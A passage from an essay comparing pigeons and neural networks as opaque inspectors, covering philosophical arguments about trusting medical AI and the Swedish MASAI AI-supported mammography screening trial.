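The legend is right that the network would pass the test on held-back photographs, because they share the weather of the training set. But *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely vary the brightness and color of training images so that a network cannot depend on either. They also make heat maps showing which parts of an image most influenced the verdict. When researchers in 2011 trained image classifiers on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, accuracy fell, though not to zero. In one case, accuracy for cars fell from 57 to 36 percent.

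A partial failure can still be serious in a hospital. Varying the brightness helps only with that cue, and each of the others needs its own remedy. Heat maps are good at exposing a proxy in one place, such as the copyright watermark that one older classifier used to recognize horses. They help less when the proxy, such as a scanner's graininess, covers the whole image, including the lungs.

### How alike the learning is

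Pigeons and networks resemble each other partly for historical reasons. In *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, Crair (2025) traces reinforcement learning to Skinner's school of psychology. In this kind of machine learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Richard Sutton, who studied psychology before developing the method with Andrew Barto from the late 1970s, told Crair that it is "basically instrumental learning", another name for operant conditioning.

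Image classifiers usually learn differently, through supervised learning, where the program gets the correct label for each example and adjusts itself to reduce its error. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that such feedback drives most of modern AI, and that its success lends modest support to the old idea that minds learn by gradually adjusting associations. Sutton has objected that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature. Rothschild agrees that the most literal form doesn't, but suggests that animals may have found ways to turn their problems into something like it.

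When there are only two possible answers, a pigeon that pecks "benign" and gets no food has in effect learned that the label was "malignant". With ten diagnoses, a missing pellet would rule out only one, while a supervised network would still be given the right answer every time. But the cancer experiment had only two, so its pigeons received much the same information as a network trained on the same images, and both can satisfy the trainer by relying on a proxy for the diagnosis.

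They differ more in how they use the information. Rothschild points out that AI systems train on vastly more data than any human encounters, use learning methods with no known counterpart in biology, and fail in ways that people do not. AI systems also train on far more data than pigeons do. Before its first test on new tissue, each bird trained on full-color images had completed 2,880 scored trials with only 24 images, while the pneumonia study drew on more than 150,000 X-rays. But the bird began with a visual system that evolved for tasks such as finding seeds in clutter, which Levenson and colleagues compare to finding white specks in a mammogram. A new network has no evolved visual system, although developers often start with a network already trained on a million ordinary photographs.

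Crair writes that AI has "supercharged the simple associative processes of the pigeon brain". This fairly describes the role of reward but overstates what is known about the brain, since nobody knows whether pigeons adjust their associations the way a network adjusts its numbers. Rothschild is more careful and asks only what would follow if AI turned out to be a good model of human learning.

Each pigeon has to learn the job for itself, whereas a developer can copy a trained network in seconds. But pooling the verdicts of the four pigeons that voted on the tissue images helped because the birds made partly different mistakes. A vote among identical copies of a network adds nothing, since they all make the same mistake when given the same image.

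## When an inspector that cannot explain itself should be trusted: AI in radiology

Hospitals face a larger version of the drug company's decision, because neural networks can now do part of a radiologist's job. Wachter recounts in *Premature Autopsy* that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on these networks, said "we should stop training radiologists now". Hinton thought it was obvious that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists within five years.

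### Alvarado's pigeon

In *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?* (2022), the philosopher Ramón Alvarado answers Hinton with a thought experiment about a pigeon. He grants, for the sake of argument, the usual case for replacement, which is that networks are more accurate than radiologists, cost less and predict better. He then supposes that the same is true of a pigeon. A hospital would still not have enough reason to trust the pigeon in the way Hinton wants it to trust a network, so accuracy, cost and predictive power can't be enough reason to trust the network either.

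He then withdraws the concession, arguing that nobody has shown networks to be as reliable as a medical device needs to be, and that there are fundamental obstacles to showing it. He concludes that there are no good reasons to advocate replacing radiologists with networks.

Alvarado's pigeons probably come from the cancer-image experiments, not from Verhave. His abstract mentions only "a pigeon", but the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, an article about his work, opens with birds that detect cancerous masses on X-rays. The example is unfortunate because the pigeons of Levenson and colleagues did no better than chance on new images of masses. No prominent writer on AI appears to cite Verhave by name. Crair, for example, covers Skinner and the cancer images but not Verhave's capsules.

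The argument depends on why a hospital should turn the pigeon down. If the reason is that nobody has tested the bird enough, more testing would remove the objection. If the reason is that a pigeon in a hospital is absurd, which is how the committee reacted to Skinner's bird, that implies nothing about networks. Someone who thinks the drug company was wrong to refuse could draw the opposite conclusion, that a well-tested pigeon and a well-tested network both deserve the job.

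Alvarado worries mostly about opacity. According to the University of Oregon article, he thinks that when nobody knows how a program reached its answer, the answer is hard to question. He also sees harm even when the program is right, because people who defer to it lose standing as "knowers", people whose knowledge counts. This worry applies to pigeons as well as networks, but it is a better argument against removing radiologists than against giving them a program to work with, since a hospital with no radiologists would have nobody to question the verdicts.

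Part of the dispute is about the word "trust". Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. If that is right, a hospital may not need trust in this sense, just as people rely on thermometers without it.

### The case for a tested record

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors can be justified in believing an opaque program if the process that produces its results is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism. According to its formal version, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be right than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far.

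A pigeon that chose at random between two keys would judge ten capsules in a row correctly about once in 1,000 tries. Its chance of judging the eleventh correctly would still be 50 percent, compared with 99 percent for a bird that is right 99 percent of the time. After ten correct verdicts, the two birds would have identical records, so an employer would need other evidence to tell them apart.

Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable. Developers can check the program against known answers and experimental data, test whether its results are an artifact of how they built the model, look at how earlier systems performed in use, and ask experts. Verhave had some evidence of the first kind for his birds, and he was an expert. But no account mentions a test under changed conditions or a factory that had used pigeons before. The company could have fully accepted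 computational reliabilism and still refused to use the birds, though it would then have had to say which test it wanted.

Engineers usually explain an opaque program with a second program, which produces something like a heat map or a decision tree. Durán and Jongsma object that the second program is opaque too, so a doctor has no more reason to believe it than the first. This is a good objection to taking a heat map on faith, but it is weaker when the map suggests an experiment, such as covering a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray and running the image again.

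Doctors have often managed without explanations. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic breast operations because they believed removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong.

Radiologists cannot fully explain their decisions either. Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, points out that very little of what the brain does with an image reaches consciousness, and that people are often wrong about why they made a decision. In one experiment he cites, researchers asked some people whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller than 150 meters and others whether it was taller than 25 meters. When both groups then estimated its height, the first group's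 answers were almost three times as high as the second's.

Mazurowski adds that AI programs and radiologists face different standards. Developers have to show that a program matches the average radiologist, a test that about half of radiologists would fail. Few radiologists take such a test, because hospitals rarely check them against large sets of cases with known answers. He still thinks mistrust of AI is justified, and wants people to apply the same mistrust to radiologists. He also accepts that a radiologist's explanation is useful. Unlike a pigeon's peck, it helps to train students and lets a colleague look at the same mass and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

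### New conditions, blame and appeal

A good record can go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. When patients who live near a toxic factory have unclear scans, the program rightly leans toward a serious diagnosis. Then the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the program still leans the same way, so some patients have surgery they don't need.

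An explanation could help here, because a doctor who saw that the program was using the patient's zip code might remember that the factory had shut. Checking individual results would help less. A drug company can cut open a rejected capsule, but once a surgeon has removed a tumor, nobody can find out whether it would have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomized trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment. This partly supports the other side, since a randomized trial tests a program's results without explaining them.

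Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies from place to place. They mention Watson for Oncology, an AI system for cancer care that was not equally reliable at a New York cancer center and a Copenhagen hospital. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that their list of evidence can be extended, for example with a measure of the uncertainty in each of the program's verdicts.

It is also unclear who should take the blame for an error. Some ethicists argue that a doctor who can't explain a program's verdict can't be responsible for it. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for MRI scanners they don't fully understand. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a scanner produces a picture for the doctor to judge, while a diagnostic program does some of the judging. In their response to reviewers, Durán and Jongsma add that doctors should be able to tell whether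 a verdict is reasonable, understand the data behind it, and notice when their own skills are fading.

This assumes that doctors know when to overrule the program. Véliz and colleagues worry about automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable automated advice is. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar, radiologists instead gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view. They also failed to allow for the overlap between what they knew and what the AI had used, a problem much like the paired pigeons' shared errors. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help. If so, keeping a human involved could make diagnoses worse even if it reassures patients.

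A person may also want to challenge a verdict. The University of Oregon article describes Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner with a consistently good record who was refused parole after a program scored his risk. Neither he, his lawyers nor the parole board could see what had gone into the score. Véliz and colleagues point out that a program that recommends chemotherapy may contain a hidden assumption about how much pain a longer life is worth. Durán and Jongsma blame such problems on a lack of choice, not on opacity. They suggest that a program should offer a ranked list of treatments for the doctor and patient to discuss.

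The ability to appeal matters most when there is no other way to check the verdict. If a reader wrongly suspects cancer on a mammogram, further tests can show the mistake, but a prisoner denied parole can't prove that he would have stayed out of trouble. Even in breast screening, further tests protect only against false alarms, because a woman whose cancer the reader has missed gets a normal result and has no reason to challenge it.

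### The Swedish screening trial

Sweden has run the kind of large trial that the drug company never did. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

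Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Their number is a rough count of misses, although some tumors will have grown too late for any reader to see. The table's group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and its detection rates come from a 2026 expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

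| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, by ruling out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher. It narrowly succeeded, since the rate was 12 percent lower with AI and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. So the trial does not show that AI prevents interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the 12 percent as an established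 reduction.

The evidence for the rise in sensitivity is better, but it is hard to interpret. The detection rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. A later screening might have caught some of them at a more dangerous stage. Others might never have done any harm, and treating those would be the overtreatment that Véliz and colleagues describe. The European position paper suggests that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but only longer follow-up can settle the question.

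False alarms were as common with AI as without it. For every 1,000 women in the AI group, readers found about 6 cancers and called back about 15 women who didn't have cancer. Most callbacks were wrong even though readers were right about nearly everyone, because cancer was rare, as skags are on some capsule belts.

A radiologist still read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the new method cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. If each mammogram in the control group was read exactly twice, those in the AI group were read about 1.12 times on average, so roughly one in eight still had a second reader. The equivalent in a capsule factory would be human inspectors still checking every tray while a pigeon chose which trays needed a second check.

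The trial therefore can't show how well the software would do alone, but other studies give some idea. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one program working alone beat 61 percent of 101 radiologists on nine earlier sets of test cases. It also reports that AI did only about as well as people when researchers compared it with the original readings from real screening programs.

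### Whether people accept it

Health services have begun to accept AI readers that work with radiologists. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, and according to the European position paper, it has a place in the future of mammography. Accepting a program that works alone is a bigger step. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act on their own, but not against all opaque medical AI.

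Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models. It also mentions a few medical programs that regulators already allow to work without a doctor reading the image, such as IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes.

Radiologists interviewed for a 2026 study, *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, wanted scientific validation, an assessment by an independent body, and a chance to try the AI program themselves on thousands of mammograms. Even then they would not trust it completely, and one said, "I wouldn't sign the AI results."

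There is less evidence about patients' views. More than 100,000 women took part in MASAI, but their participation is weak evidence of their attitude to AI, because both groups had the same examination and the software was used only afterwards. Durán and Jongsma cite a few small studies in which patients said what would make them trust medical AI, including reliability, better diagnosis and the continued involvement of well-trained doctors. Some patients also fear that AI will overlook what is unusual about them, and a lower average error rate would not address that fear.

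The capsule story makes a stronger claim, that the public would reject an inspector it knew to be accurate. To test this, researchers would have to tell patients that an AI was at least as accurate as a radiologist and let them choose between the two, with no doctor checking the AI. MASAI did not offer patients that choice. Its results and the Swedish adoption that followed count against the idea that institutions always refuse accurate inspectors that cannot explain themselves, but patients might still object to one that worked alone.

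### What the pigeons lacked

The AI readers had several advantages over Verhave's pigeons besides accuracy. Transpara, the software in the Swedish trial, has FDA approval and the European CE mark, so a hospital manager buying it can cite a regulator's judgment as well as the seller's. The trial compared it with the existing method on real patients, and a radiologist took part in every decision. No account of the capsule experiment mentions a regulator or a plan for people and pigeons to work together.

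Software also has a more respectable image. A hospital can tell patients that it uses AI without making them picture feathers and droppings.

The Swedish health service also had a stronger motive than the capsule company. Breast radiologists are in short supply, and a method that saves 44 percent of their reading time is attractive even if it finds no more cancers. Mazurowski argues that hospitals adopt a program when it serves the decision-makers' interests, which are often financial. The capsule company's owners may have had no such interest in using pigeons, however accurate the birds were.
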